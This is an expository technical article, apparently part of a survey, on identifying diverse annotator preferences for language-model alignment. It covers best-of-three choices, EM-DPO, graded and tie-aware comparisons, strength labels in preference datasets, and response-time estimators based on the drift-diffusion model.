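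The common scale doesn't affect which response has the highest average utility. The person-specific constants matter more, at least for a developer who wants to penalise unequal outcomes. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 1 unit of utility. The utilities of A and B might be 1 and 0 for everybody, or 11 and 10 for half the population and −9 and −10 for the rest. Choices and rankings can't distinguish these populations, yet the standard deviation of A's utility is 0 in the first and 10 in the second. Three-way answers identify how utilities differ between responses, but calculating risk-adjusted welfare also requires a zero point for each person.

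### How the error shrinks

For the finite-data result, annotators rank three items at a time. A list of 100 items contains 161,700 different triples, and estimating the covariances within each of them would be wasteful. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only on the order of n² triples, apart from logarithmic factors. It estimates averages and covariances within each triple, puts these estimates on a common scale and combines them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every entry of μ and Σ is accurate to within ε if the number of rankings N is at least

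C · n² · ε⁻² · γ⁻²⁴ · log(n/δ) · log⁶(n/(γε)),

where C is a constant. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rankings, and doubling the list also takes about four times as many.

The number γ comes from a further assumption, which excludes sets of items that differ so much in appeal that annotators would almost never make some of the choices. Halving γ multiplies the bound by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Far fewer rankings may be enough, because the theorem gives only a sufficient number. The theorem shows how the error depends on n and ε, but it would be a poor guide to how many rankings a developer should buy.

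A matching lower bound shows that the n² is unavoidable. If two items appear together in fewer than about log(1/δ)/(4ε²) questions, then for some population any estimator will be wrong by at least ε/4 with probability at least δ. For example, keeping the risk of an error of 0.0125 or more below 5% requires each pair to appear in about 300 questions. Since a ranking of three covers three pairs, a list of 100 items would need at least 494,000 rankings. An error of 0.0125 is a strict target when the average variance is about 1, but 100 items is also very few for a language model. Every new response is a new item, and the theorem does not cover responses that no annotator has judged.

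### Tests on sushi, films and jokes

The experiments measure whether learned correlations help to predict an individual's choices. A model receives one person's ranking of four items and must predict which of two other items that person prefers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first tried this on simulated populations, where they knew the true averages and covariances. These were the median accuracies:

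| Simulated population | Logit from pairs | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages, no correlations | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal averages, random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Equal averages, covariances of plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Random averages, random covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Random averages, covariances of plus or minus one | 79% | 95% | 95% |

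With equal averages, training on pairs was no better than guessing, as the theory predicts. The probit model trained on pairs also estimated nonzero correlations in populations that had none, and its results depended on its starting values. When the averages were unequal, the advantage of three-way data was much smaller, and in one case it disappeared.

Real preferences looked more like the unequal case. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turned rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films into pairwise and best-of-three choices. In all 16 combinations of dataset and item description, the probit model trained on best-of-three choices beat the one trained on pairs, by one to five percentage points. But the simple logit model, which ignores correlations, did equally well in 14 of the 16. It was two points worse in one and one point better in the other. They attribute the modest gain to strong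 differences in average popularity. If most people prefer the same film, a model can predict choices well without information about individual tastes.

The learned correlations made sense. On the Netflix data, the two *Kill Bill* films had a correlation of 0.57 and the first two *Spider-Man* films 0.56. The correlations also changed which items were best to offer together. The aim was to find the menu of a given size that would give diners the most expected utility if each picked a favourite. Under the logit model, the best menu of two was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The best-of-three model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides diners and tends to appeal to those who care less for either kind of tuna. With two or three items, more people found their favourite sushi on the best-of-three model's menu than on the logit model's. A developer who shows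 users two drafts to choose from faces a similar problem, though none of these experiments used people's judgments of AI responses.

### One best-of-three choice per annotator

Nothing so far has used the embedding, which lets a developer predict opinions about responses that nobody has judged. In linear utility models, a single best-of-three choice from each annotator can identify the full distribution of annotator types. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) brings this result from economics into the alignment literature. It credits the theorem to Fox, Kim and colleagues, who proved it in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (2012).

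In this model, an annotator of type θ chooses y₁ from three responses with probability

e^(θ · φ₁) / (e^(θ · φ₁) + e^(θ · φ₂) + e^(θ · φ₃)),

where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the embeddings. Unlike in Ge and colleagues' model, types can have any length. Chidambaram and colleagues use two opposed camps of equal size to prove that one comparison per person does not identify the type distribution here either.

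A short calculation shows what the third response changes. Let y₁ have a small embedding φ, and let the other responses have embeddings of zero. Averaging over the population gives

two responses: P(y₁) = 1/2 + (1/4) M₁ · φ + 0 · φᵀM₂φ + …

three responses: P(y₁) = 1/3 + (2/9) M₁ · φ + (1/27) φᵀM₂φ + …

where M₁ and M₂ are the first and second moments of the types. With two responses, the coefficient on the second moment is zero because the logistic curve is symmetric around 50%. With three, an indifferent annotator picks y₁ only a third of the time. The curve isn't symmetric around that point, so gains for supporters outweigh losses from opponents. All later coefficients are also nonzero with three responses, which means that the choice frequencies determine every moment.

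A single choice per person is enough for identification, but the signal can be faint. Suppose Ana and Ben, who differ only in their taste for warmth, each choose among a purely warm response and two responses with embeddings of zero. Ana picks the warm one 47.7% of the time and Ben 21.5%, which averages 34.6%. If both were indifferent to warmth, the average would be 33.3%. To detect this gap of 1.3 percentage points at two standard errors, a developer would need about 5,500 annotators for this one question.

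The theorem has three further conditions. First, the moments of the type distribution must not grow too fast, which holds if types are bounded or normally distributed. Second, the embeddings must be able to take any value in some region around zero, so the developer needs responses that differ slightly in every direction. Third, annotators' types must be independent of the prompts and responses they see. Random assignment would ensure this. The condition could fail if people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, because someone who asks for poetry may value different things from someone who asks for code.

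Chidambaram and colleagues' positive result for a small number of answers per person concerns one choice among at least three responses, with unlimited annotators. Halpern and colleagues instead describe that work, together with Ge and colleagues', as showing that two comparisons per annotator identify the type distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues do have a lemma about several comparisons from one person, but it requires at least as many comparisons as the embedding has coordinates. It also assumes that the person's probability of each answer is known, which a single answer doesn't reveal. The subtitle of their paper, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, is too strong as a general claim. Three responses are necessary if each person answers only once, but Ge and colleagues' theorem reaches a similar goal by linking two ordinary comparisons from the same person.

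### Finding hidden types during training

The theorem holds for any distribution of types but does not provide a practical way to train a language model. To train one, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that annotators belong to a fixed number K of hidden types. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, the implied reward of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the reference model is.

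Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains K language models, one for each type. EM stands for expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden groups. It alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and retraining the models. For each annotator, the algorithm calculates the probability of belonging to type k as

γₖ = ηₖ Pₖ / (η₁P₁ + … + η_K P_K),

where ηₖ is the current estimate of the type's share of the population, and Pₖ is the probability that model k assigns to all of that annotator's answers together. It then retrains every model on the whole dataset, but gives each annotator's answers the weight γₖ in the training of model k. The new estimate of ηₖ is the average of γₖ over all annotators. In the experiments, five rounds of this were enough to produce the final models.

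Linking several answers from the same annotator makes guesses about their type much more reliable. Suppose two types are equally common, and on each question the first type gives a certain answer 60% of the time and the second gives it 40% of the time. After one such answer, the annotator has a 60% chance of being the first type. If the annotator gives it on 19 of 32 questions, about what we would expect from the first type, the chance rises to 92%. With only one answer per person, the algorithm can't classify individuals this confidently, even when it can determine the overall mix of types from the data.

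Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, and that expectation–maximization depends on its starting point and can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The number of types is also a guess. They chose it by testing different values on a validation set with extensive answers from people of every type. A developer might not have such data.

### One model for all types

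A developer who cannot tell which group a new user belongs to needs one model for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the model that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average utility it would get from the model trained for it, minus the average utility it gets from the shared model.

This rule differs from maximising the utility of the worst-off group, the approach taken in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Suppose one group could get at most 10 and another at most 3. One shared model gives them 6 and 3, and a second gives them 8 and 2. The first model is better for the worst-off group, but its largest regret is 4. The second model's largest regret is 2, so the regret rule selects it. Both rules require comparing utilities between groups, so they depend on how strong preferences are and not only on which response wins each comparison.

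Computing regret exactly during training takes a lot of computation, so the team uses an approximation. They train the shared model on everyone's answers, check which groups have the highest regret, give more weight to annotators who probably belong to those groups, and repeat.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested both stages with simulated annotators and Mistral 7B, a small open language model. The test most relevant to the theorem used 990 phrases from a personality questionnaire. Of the three simulated personalities, two had exactly opposite preferences and each made up 30% of annotators, while the third made up 40%. Each annotator answered one question, choosing from either two or three phrases. For each personality, the table gives accuracy on new comparisons, using the model in each set that suited that personality best.

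| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, best-of-three choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, comparisons | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Simple clustering, then DPO, best-of-three choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate DPO models with known types and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

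Best-of-three choices improved results for the two opposed personalities, as the theorem suggests. The experiment only partly supports Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that these choices work best with EM-DPO on both of their measures. Ordinary DPO was the most accurate for the third personality among methods that were not given the types, and simple clustering gave the first personality a larger margin between preferred and rejected phrases than EM-DPO did. Weighted by group size, EM-DPO's accuracy rose from 58.0% with comparisons to 60.4% with best-of-three choices, compared with 74.4% when the types were known. A choice among three phrases also contains more information than a choice between two, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from telling the two opposed personalities apart.

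In another test, they simulated 1,500 annotators from national survey answers in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each annotator made 32 ordinary comparisons. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The differences were at most three percentage points.

The regret rule gave clearer results. On the survey data, its largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for one ordinary DPO model and 3.54 for picking one of the separate models at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The personality figures cover four inferred groups, although the simulation had three personalities, and they rely on the rewards implied by the trained models. They therefore measure fairness between the groups the algorithm found, which may differ from the actual groups.

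### When three responses are not enough

Older work also assumes a few hidden types of annotator, as EM-DPO does, but it gives each type its own weight for every response, with no embedding connecting the responses. The usual model is a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. An annotator of a given type picks a response as best with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next best from those that remain in the same way, and so on. With two responses, each type's model is the Bradley–Terry model.

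Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that k types are not identified from a list of 2k − 1 or fewer responses, even if every annotator ranks the whole list. Two types therefore need at least four responses. Their construction yields a simple example with three. In both of the following populations, everyone regards B and C as equally good:

| | Smaller group | Larger group |
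|---|---|---|
| First population | 20% of people, who choose A as best 20% of the time | 80% of people, who choose A as best 60% of the time |
| Second population | 30% of people, who choose A as best 80% of the time | 70% of people, who choose A as best 40% of the time |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Because B and C are interchangeable, each of the six possible orders is as common in one population as in the other, so no amount of ranking data on these three responses could distinguish the populations. Yet A's average lead in utility over B is 0.74 in the first population and 0.83 in the second.

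Four responses are enough for two types. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2k responses are enough for k types when k is larger. They also prove a weaker guarantee for lists of six or more responses, which holds for all but a negligible set of mixtures. It covers two types with six responses, six types with eight and 24 types with ten. These results are a reason for caution when interpreting hidden groups. For example, an earlier analysis of an Irish election divided voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. With so few candidates, a different set of blocs might explain the same rankings equally well.

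A developer can identify two types without asking annotators to rank all four responses. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that choices of the best among two, three and four responses are together sufficient, but that choices among at most three are not. If the developer knows that the two types are equally common, *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) proves that choices among two and three responses are sufficient, but that comparisons alone are not.

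| Assumption about annotators | Smallest sufficient question size |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed utilities for a fixed list | three, as rankings or as best-of-three choices plus comparisons |
| Linear utilities with logistic noise and any well-behaved type distribution | three, as best-of-three choices |
| Two equally common types with separate scores for each response | three, with comparisons as well |
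| Two types in unknown proportions with separate scores for each response | four |
| k types with separate scores for each response | at least 2k, even for rankings of the whole list |

The linear model can identify infinitely many types from three responses because each person answers every possible question according to the same preference type. In the example above, a developer could change A slightly, ask new annotators, and see how the shares change. The two groups in each population would react differently, so the two populations would produce different shares. If each response has its own unrelated score, changing A creates a new response with new unknown scores, and the developer learns nothing more about the original A.

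## Asking how strong a preference is

Annotators can also report how strong a preference is, as well as which way it points. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, a graded comparison, which amounts to asking "Do you strongly prefer the first response?" The annotator says yes if the first response's utility exceeds the second's by at least a threshold τ:

graded answer = 1 if θ · q ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

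As before, θ is the annotator's type and q is the difference between the two embeddings. θ and q both have length 1, and τ lies between 0 and 1. The answer is still a single bit, because "no" covers both a weak preference for the first response and any preference for the second.

The answer to a graded comparison depends on the length of q, unlike the answer to an ordinary one, because doubling q would turn some weak preferences into strong ones. The developer therefore needs pairs of responses whose embeddings differ by a set amount in every direction, which is a stronger requirement than before.

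Ordinary comparisons cannot distinguish a population split evenly over whether responses should be brief from one split evenly over whether they should be warm. But if everyone is asked whether they strongly prefer the briefer of two equally warm responses, the half of the first population that prefers brevity will say yes. Nobody in the second population will, because they care only about warmth and so find the two responses equally good.

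### How a threshold breaks the symmetry

Ordinary comparisons miss opposed camps because the shares choosing each response always sum to one. A threshold leaves out the people with weak preferences. If G(q) is the share who say yes, then

G(q) + G(−q) = 1 − (share with a weak preference on this pair).

This sum varies from pair to pair. In the population split over brevity, it is 1 for a pair that differs only in brevity and 0 for a pair that differs only in warmth.

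Ge and colleagues prove that, for almost every threshold, one graded answer per person identifies the entire type distribution. They recover the moments one after another. The second moment is easy to work out in two dimensions. For each direction q, multiply the table of products of q's coordinates by G(q), and let T be the average of these tables over all directions. An annotator says yes when q lies within an angle a = arccos τ of θ, and integrating over those directions gives

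T = (τ√(1 − τ²) / π) M₂ + b I, where b = (a − τ√(1 − τ²)) / (2π).

I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A developer who knows τ can solve for M₂. At τ = 0, the M₂ term is zero, so the developer cannot learn M₂ from ordinary comparisons.

For the population split over brevity, with types (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and τ = 0.5, T has entries of 0.236 for brevity and 0.098 for warmth. Subtracting b = 0.098 and dividing by 0.138 gives 1 and 0, the correct second moments.

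### Why some thresholds fail

For higher moments, the same average contains the kth moment times a factor that depends on τ, plus terms built from lower moments that the developer already knows. The developer can solve for the kth moment unless that factor is zero. For τ between 0 and 1, the factor is never zero for the first two moments, but it is zero at one threshold for the third moment, one for the fourth, two for the fifth, and so on. There are infinitely many such thresholds in total, but a threshold drawn at random avoids them all with probability 1.

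In two dimensions, the bad threshold for the third moment is 0.5. At this threshold, annotators say yes when their type lies within 60 degrees of q, a sector of 120 degrees. Suppose a population has three equally common types spaced 120 degrees apart. Wherever q points, the sector contains one third of the population (apart from ties at its edges). The same is true if all three types are reversed, so graded answers at this threshold can't distinguish the original population from the reversed one. At τ = 0.6, the sector shrinks to 106 degrees, and a question aimed directly at one of the original types gets a yes from a third of the original population and from nobody in the reversed one.

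Ordinary comparisons identify all odd moments, so they would also distinguish these two populations. A label that records both the direction and strength of a preference can therefore distinguish more populations than a graded answer alone.

Ge and colleagues give no bound on how many annotators a graded comparison requires. Near a bad threshold, the multiple is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies sampling error. To bound the error, they would need to know how far a given τ is from the nearest bad threshold. In two dimensions, there are bad thresholds arbitrarily close to every τ, although each moment has only a few. The second moment's multiple is close to zero only when τ is near 0 or 1. It is 0.159 at τ = 0.71 but only 0.016 at τ = 0.05, where the same accuracy would take at least a hundred times as many annotators.

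### Strength labels in existing datasets

Some developers already collect strength labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, and released individual judgments that had previously been public only in aggregate. MultiPref's annotators choose a response or declare a tie, then say whether their choice is slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues calculated strength from the scores, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

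| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Agreement (weighted kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Annotators favour different responses, at least one significantly | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

The last row matters most here because it counts the pairs on which strong but opposing preferences could be mistaken for indifference. HelpSteer2 has fewer disagreements than MultiPref, but more in which annotators on both sides have significant preferences. This may partly reflect how strength was measured, since subtracting one score from another differs from asking whether a response is significantly better.

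Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to taste and unclear prompts. In their sample, differences over length contributed to 38% of MultiPref disagreements and 44% of HelpSteer2 disagreements, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. However, three of the researchers inferred these causes by reading the responses, and they agreed only moderately. Nobody asked the annotators the same question twice, so some of the strong disagreement could come from people who would have answered differently the second time.

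Reward models' scores largely failed to reflect these divisions. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when no annotator opposed the majority's choice. When annotators had significant preferences on both sides, it predicted a gap of 1.34, compared with 0.86 when most people called the pair a tie. Training on every individual judgment did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues got better results by having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number.

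### Ties as a weak form of grading

A tie option also makes a comparison graded, because an annotator picks a winner only if the difference seems large enough. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that people declared a tie in 29.4% of comparisons in a public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models. Their method, also called TODO, adapts DPO to "ternary preferences", meaning a win, a tie or a loss between two responses. Chidambaram and colleagues use the same term for choices among three responses.

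TODO adds a margin α > 0 to the Bradley–Terry rule. If μ is the reward difference between y and y′, then

P(y wins) = σ(μ − α), P(y′ wins) = σ(−μ − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If we apply this rule to individual annotators, ties can separate indifference from conflict. With α = 0.5, indifferent annotators declare a tie 24% of the time. Annotators in two opposed camps, each preferring its own response by 4, do so only 2% of the time. Yet the wins split evenly in both populations.

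TODO learns one reward for everybody, so it does not use ties in this way. Guo and colleagues test whether ties improve ordinary training, with mixed results. With a small Mistral model and human labels from Chatbot Arena, replacing some of the clear preferences with ties raised TODO's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5%. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scores the responses and equal scores count as ties, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%.

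### When "strong" means different things

The main objection to strength labels is that people may use the word "strong" differently. Suppose everyone prefers one response to another by 0.5, but half the annotators call a preference strong if it is above 0.3 and the other half only if it is above 0.7. The labels would suggest that half the population cares much more than the rest.

If these habits are unrelated to people's tastes, the formula for T still holds with its two coefficients averaged over everyone's thresholds, but the developer has to know those averages. The problem is more serious if people who care about warmth, for example, also say "strongly" more readily. Each group's contribution to the formula is then multiplied by a different factor, so the estimated second moment is wrong.

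Annotators might also judge strength relative to their own usual preferences. This would fit the theorem's assumption that all types have length 1, but it would hide differences in how much people care overall.

One approach is to compare strength labels only within the same person. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with MultiPref's labels because the meaning of a stated strength may depend on the annotator. If someone reports a clear preference on one pair and a slight preference on another, the method ranks the first preference as stronger. It therefore needs multiple answers known to come from the same person, which removes the main advantage of asking each person a single graded question.

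The steps on a rating scale may also be unequal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses labels from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3 that run from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Its reward models learn the boundaries between these seven labels, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. But the models apply the same boundaries to all annotators, so they don't account for differences in annotators' standards.

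Some evidence suggests that people understand strength labels in similar ways. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of HelpSteer3 that left out one annotator at a time. The more strongly the others preferred a response, the more likely the left-out annotator was to favour it too. However, the audit included only pairs on which all the other annotators favoured the same response, so it provides little evidence about pairs that divide people into camps. It also does not establish that the steps on the scale are equal.

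Strength labels can be useful even without an exact numerical meaning. In *Voting with Preference Intensities*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023) let voters rank the options and mark any place where they like one option much more than the next. A professor choosing a restaurant from these rankings might give each voter's four options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, with a bigger drop at each mark, but Kahng and colleagues point out that it is unclear how big that drop should be. Instead of assuming exact utilities, they judge voting rules by distortion, a worst-case measure, and design rules that are near-optimal on it. They also show that rules that ignore intensity can lose a lot of welfare. A mark can improve a worst-case guarantee only if it reliably implies something about utility, so this approach deals better with imprecise marks than with voters who use them in different senses.

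### Asking which preference is stronger

A developer could avoid the word "strong" by asking people to compare two of their own preferences. In *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, Gerasimou (2026) suggests questions such as "Do you prefer a to b more than you prefer c to d?" He studies how to allocate goods such as tickets, and he doubts that people can put precise numbers on their preferences, citing voting experiments in which different numerical scales led to different results. Once a person's preferences are known, the number of steps his procedure takes to rank the differences between them grows with the square of the number of items.

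In the linear model, this question has a useful property. Let q and q′ be the embedding differences for the two pairs. The first preference is stronger when |θ · q| > |θ · q′|, which is true exactly when

θ · (q − q′) and θ · (q + q′) have the same sign.

Each of these signs is the answer to an ordinary comparison, so a single answer about relative strength shows whether the same person's answers to two such comparisons would agree. A developer can identify the second moment without a threshold by averaging these agreements over many questions. In the population split over brevity, everyone's preference about brevity is stronger than their preference about warmth, while in the population split over warmth the reverse is true. Multiplying someone's type by ten would not change which of their preferences is stronger.

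But the developer must measure each difference in the direction that the person prefers, and Gerasimou's procedure ensures this by finding out people's preferences first. If the developer instead asked whether a's advantage over b exceeds c's advantage over d, counting disadvantages as negative, the answer would depend only on the sign of θ · (q − q′) and would be no more informative than an ordinary comparison.

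These questions show how one person's preferences compare with one another, but a group decision needs a further rule. Gerasimou proposes comparing how high an improvement ranks among each person's own possible improvements. Suppose one football fan values tickets to three matches at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and another values them at $100, $40 and $20. A utilitarian who treats these amounts as utilities would give the best ticket to the first fan, because it is worth $500 more than the second-best to that fan and only $60 more to the other. Gerasimou's rule favours the second fan, because moving from the second-best ticket to the best is a bigger improvement for that fan than moving from the worst to the second-best ($60 against $20), while for the first fan it is a smaller one ($500 against $700).

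Gerasimou also finds that his allocation method gives some people a reason to misreport how strong their preferences are. Paid annotators may have little to gain from exaggerating, but users who want to influence a shared model might benefit from it.

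## How response time reveals preference intensity

Response time, the time an annotator takes to label a comparison, is evidence of how strong their preference is, and annotators don't have to be asked for it. A website can record it in the background.

The idea rests on an old finding in psychology, that people decide faster when the options differ more. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, cite experiments on judging which of two numbers is larger and a 1937 study of favourite colours. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that response times often fall as a preference gets stronger. This means that people spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that it takes longer to discover that one is indifferent than to recognise a clear preference.

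### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes this pattern mathematically. An annotator who compares y with y′ gathers evidence, which starts at zero. Its average speed is v, called the drift, which equals the utility of y minus the utility of y′. Random noise also pushes the evidence up and down, with a variance of t over a period of length t. The annotator chooses y as soon as the evidence reaches a boundary at +a, or y′ as soon as it reaches −a, where a is larger for more cautious annotators.

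Let z be 1 if the annotator chooses y and −1 otherwise, and let T be the response time. The model gives

P(z = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)),

E[z] = tanh(av),

E[T] = (a/v) tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For an indifferent annotator, v is zero and the mean time is a². With a = 1/2, the choice rule is exactly Bradley–Terry.

Dividing the mean choice by the mean time leaves a simple ratio:

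E[z] / E[T] = v/a.

We can also derive the ratio directly. Noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is v times the mean time. That evidence is always +a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean choice. Setting these two expressions equal gives the ratio.

The table below uses a = 1/2. The last column gives the times in seconds, assuming that an indifferent annotator takes 10 seconds on average, so one unit of time is 40 seconds.

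| Utility difference v | Chooses y | Mean time | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.190 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.099 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 | 2.0 |

Between v = 5 and v = 10, the choice probability hardly changes, but the mean time halves. Suppose two annotators with these preferences could each answer the question 25 times independently. All their labels would probably be the same, but their average times would be about 3.9 and 2.0 seconds, with standard errors of roughly 0.5 and 0.2, so we could tell the annotators apart. Labels are more useful for weak preferences, since moving from v = 0 to v = 1 raises the choice probability by 23 percentage points and shortens the mean time by only 8%.

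In this model, an annotator's response time on a given question is independent of the answer. Someone with v = 1 takes as long, on average, to pick y′ as to pick y. Response time therefore helps reveal the size of the preference, but only the label shows its direction.

### When the boundary is unknown

A long response time can come from a weak preference or from a cautious annotator. Suppose one annotator has v = 2 and a = 1/2, and another has v = 1 and a = 1. Both choose y 88% of the time, because choices depend only on the product av, which is 1 for both. But the first takes 0.19 units of time on average and the second 0.76.

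With enough timed answers from one person, we can recover both v and a. The choice frequencies give av, and the ratio of mean choice to mean time gives v/a. Their product is v², and av divided by v/a is a². For the first annotator, av is 1 and v/a is 4, so v is 2 and a is 1/2. For the second, av and v/a are both 1, so v and a are too. Without the choice frequencies, we would know only v/a, which is still enough to rank one person's preferences by intensity if that person is equally cautious on every question.

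Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, build an estimator on this ratio. For each timed answer they compute the loss

t · g²/2 − z · g,

where g is a model's prediction of the ratio for that question. If many answers to one question share the same prediction, the average loss is lowest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. Minimising the loss over all questions therefore fits the ratio, and we do not need to know how response times are distributed.

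In the linear model, g is θ · q/a, so the loss is quadratic in θ. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan prove that with a single pass of gradient descent through n answers, the expected squared error in the predicted utility differences falls in proportion to 1/n. This bound holds even if the questions barely cover some directions of the embedding space, because errors in those directions hardly affect the predictions.

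Some annotators may lean towards one response before they weigh any evidence, so the evidence starts above or below zero. If these starting points average out to zero, the ratio is still v/a, although the full distribution of times becomes hard to work with. The method also extends to "race" models, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach its threshold is chosen.

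They tested the method on an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted the model to 100 choices from each participant and predicted another 40. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and they were more accurate with response times than with choices alone. The estimates with response times also implied that people were more patient.

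### Why pooling timed answers fails

That estimator assumes all the answers reflect the same preferences. Suppose instead that half the annotators have v = 5, the other half have v = −1, and everyone has a = 1/2. The average utility difference is 2. The mean choice is (0.987 − 0.462)/2 = 0.262 and the mean time is (0.099 + 0.231)/2 = 0.165. Multiplying their ratio, 1.59, by a gives an estimate of 0.80 rather than 2.

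The estimate is too low because the pooled ratio weights each group by its share of the total time, which gives slow deciders more weight. The group with v = −1 takes up 70% of that time, so the estimate is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.80. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labels alone would give an even lower estimate of 0.54.

Pooling can also give the wrong sign. The mean time is always positive, so the pooled ratio has the same sign as the mean choice and matches the majority label. If 30% of annotators have v = 5 and the other 70% have v = −1, the average v is 0.8, but y wins only 48.6% of the comparisons and the pooled estimate is −0.07.

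Computing az/t for each answer and then averaging the results overestimates the strength of preferences, because noise makes some answers very fast and dividing by a very small time produces a very large number. Under the model, the average is 6.9 for annotators with v = 5 and −1.8 for those with v = −1. In the evenly divided population, the estimate would be 2.6 instead of 2.

### One timed answer per person

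Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, remove this error by weighting the answers. They assume that each annotator answers once and anonymously, that utility differences vary across people in any way within some bound, and that everyone has the same boundary a. They look for a weight w(t) such that the average of z · w(T) equals v for every annotator, whatever v is.

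Since choice and time are independent for a given v, and the mean choice is tanh(av), the average weight must be v/tanh(av). For an annotator with drift v, response times have the density

f₀(t) · cosh(av) · e^(−v²t/2),

where f₀ is the density for an indifferent annotator and cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^(−x). Averaging the weight with this density turns the requirement into

∫ w(t) f₀(t) e^(−st) dt = √(2s) / sinh(a√(2s)), with s = v²/2,

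where sinh(x) is half the difference between e^x and e^(−x). The left side is the Laplace transform of w(t)f₀(t), and no two smooth functions have the same Laplace transform. The requirement therefore determines the weight uniquely:

w(t) = Σ (c²/t − 1) e^(−c²/(2t)) / Σ ± c e^(−c²/(2t)).

Both sums run over c = a, 3a, 5a and so on, and the signs in the denominator alternate, starting with plus. For fast answers, the weight is close to a/t − 1/a, which corrects the overshoot of the naive a/t by subtracting a fixed amount.

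With a = 1/2 and the same 40-second unit as before, the weights are as follows.

| Response time | Naive weight a/t | Correct weight w(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 | 8.0 |
| 4 seconds | 5 | 3.0 |
| 8 seconds | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 0.008 |

A developer adds the weights of everyone who chose y, subtracts the weights of everyone who chose y′, and divides by the number of annotators. In the evenly divided population, the two groups contribute 5 and −1 on average, so the estimate centres on the correct value of 2. The estimate relies heavily on the fastest answers, so a few accidental clicks could distort it badly.

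The weight depends on a, which the developer usually doesn't know. Nor can the earlier method of combining choice frequencies with the ratio recover it, since in a mixed population both are averages over different people. Echenique and colleagues estimate a from the fastest answers instead. Over very short periods noise moves the evidence much further than drift does, so how often people answer extremely quickly depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. Formally, for large λ,

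−log E[e^(−λT)] / √(2λ) approaches a.

The formula converges slowly to the true a as λ grows. For 10,000 answers, their experiments would use a λ of about 28, which gives 0.32 in our divided population, although the true a is 0.5. They calculate the logarithm at both λ and 4λ and combine the results to cancel the largest part of the error, which gives 0.46. As the number of answers grows, the estimates of the boundary and the average utility difference converge to the true values.

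### The average type from timed answers

If different annotators answer different questions, the developer can run an ordinary linear regression of z · w(t) on the embedding difference q. Echenique and colleagues prove that the coefficients converge to the average type, provided that the questions are independent of the annotators' types and their embedding differences span the embedding space.

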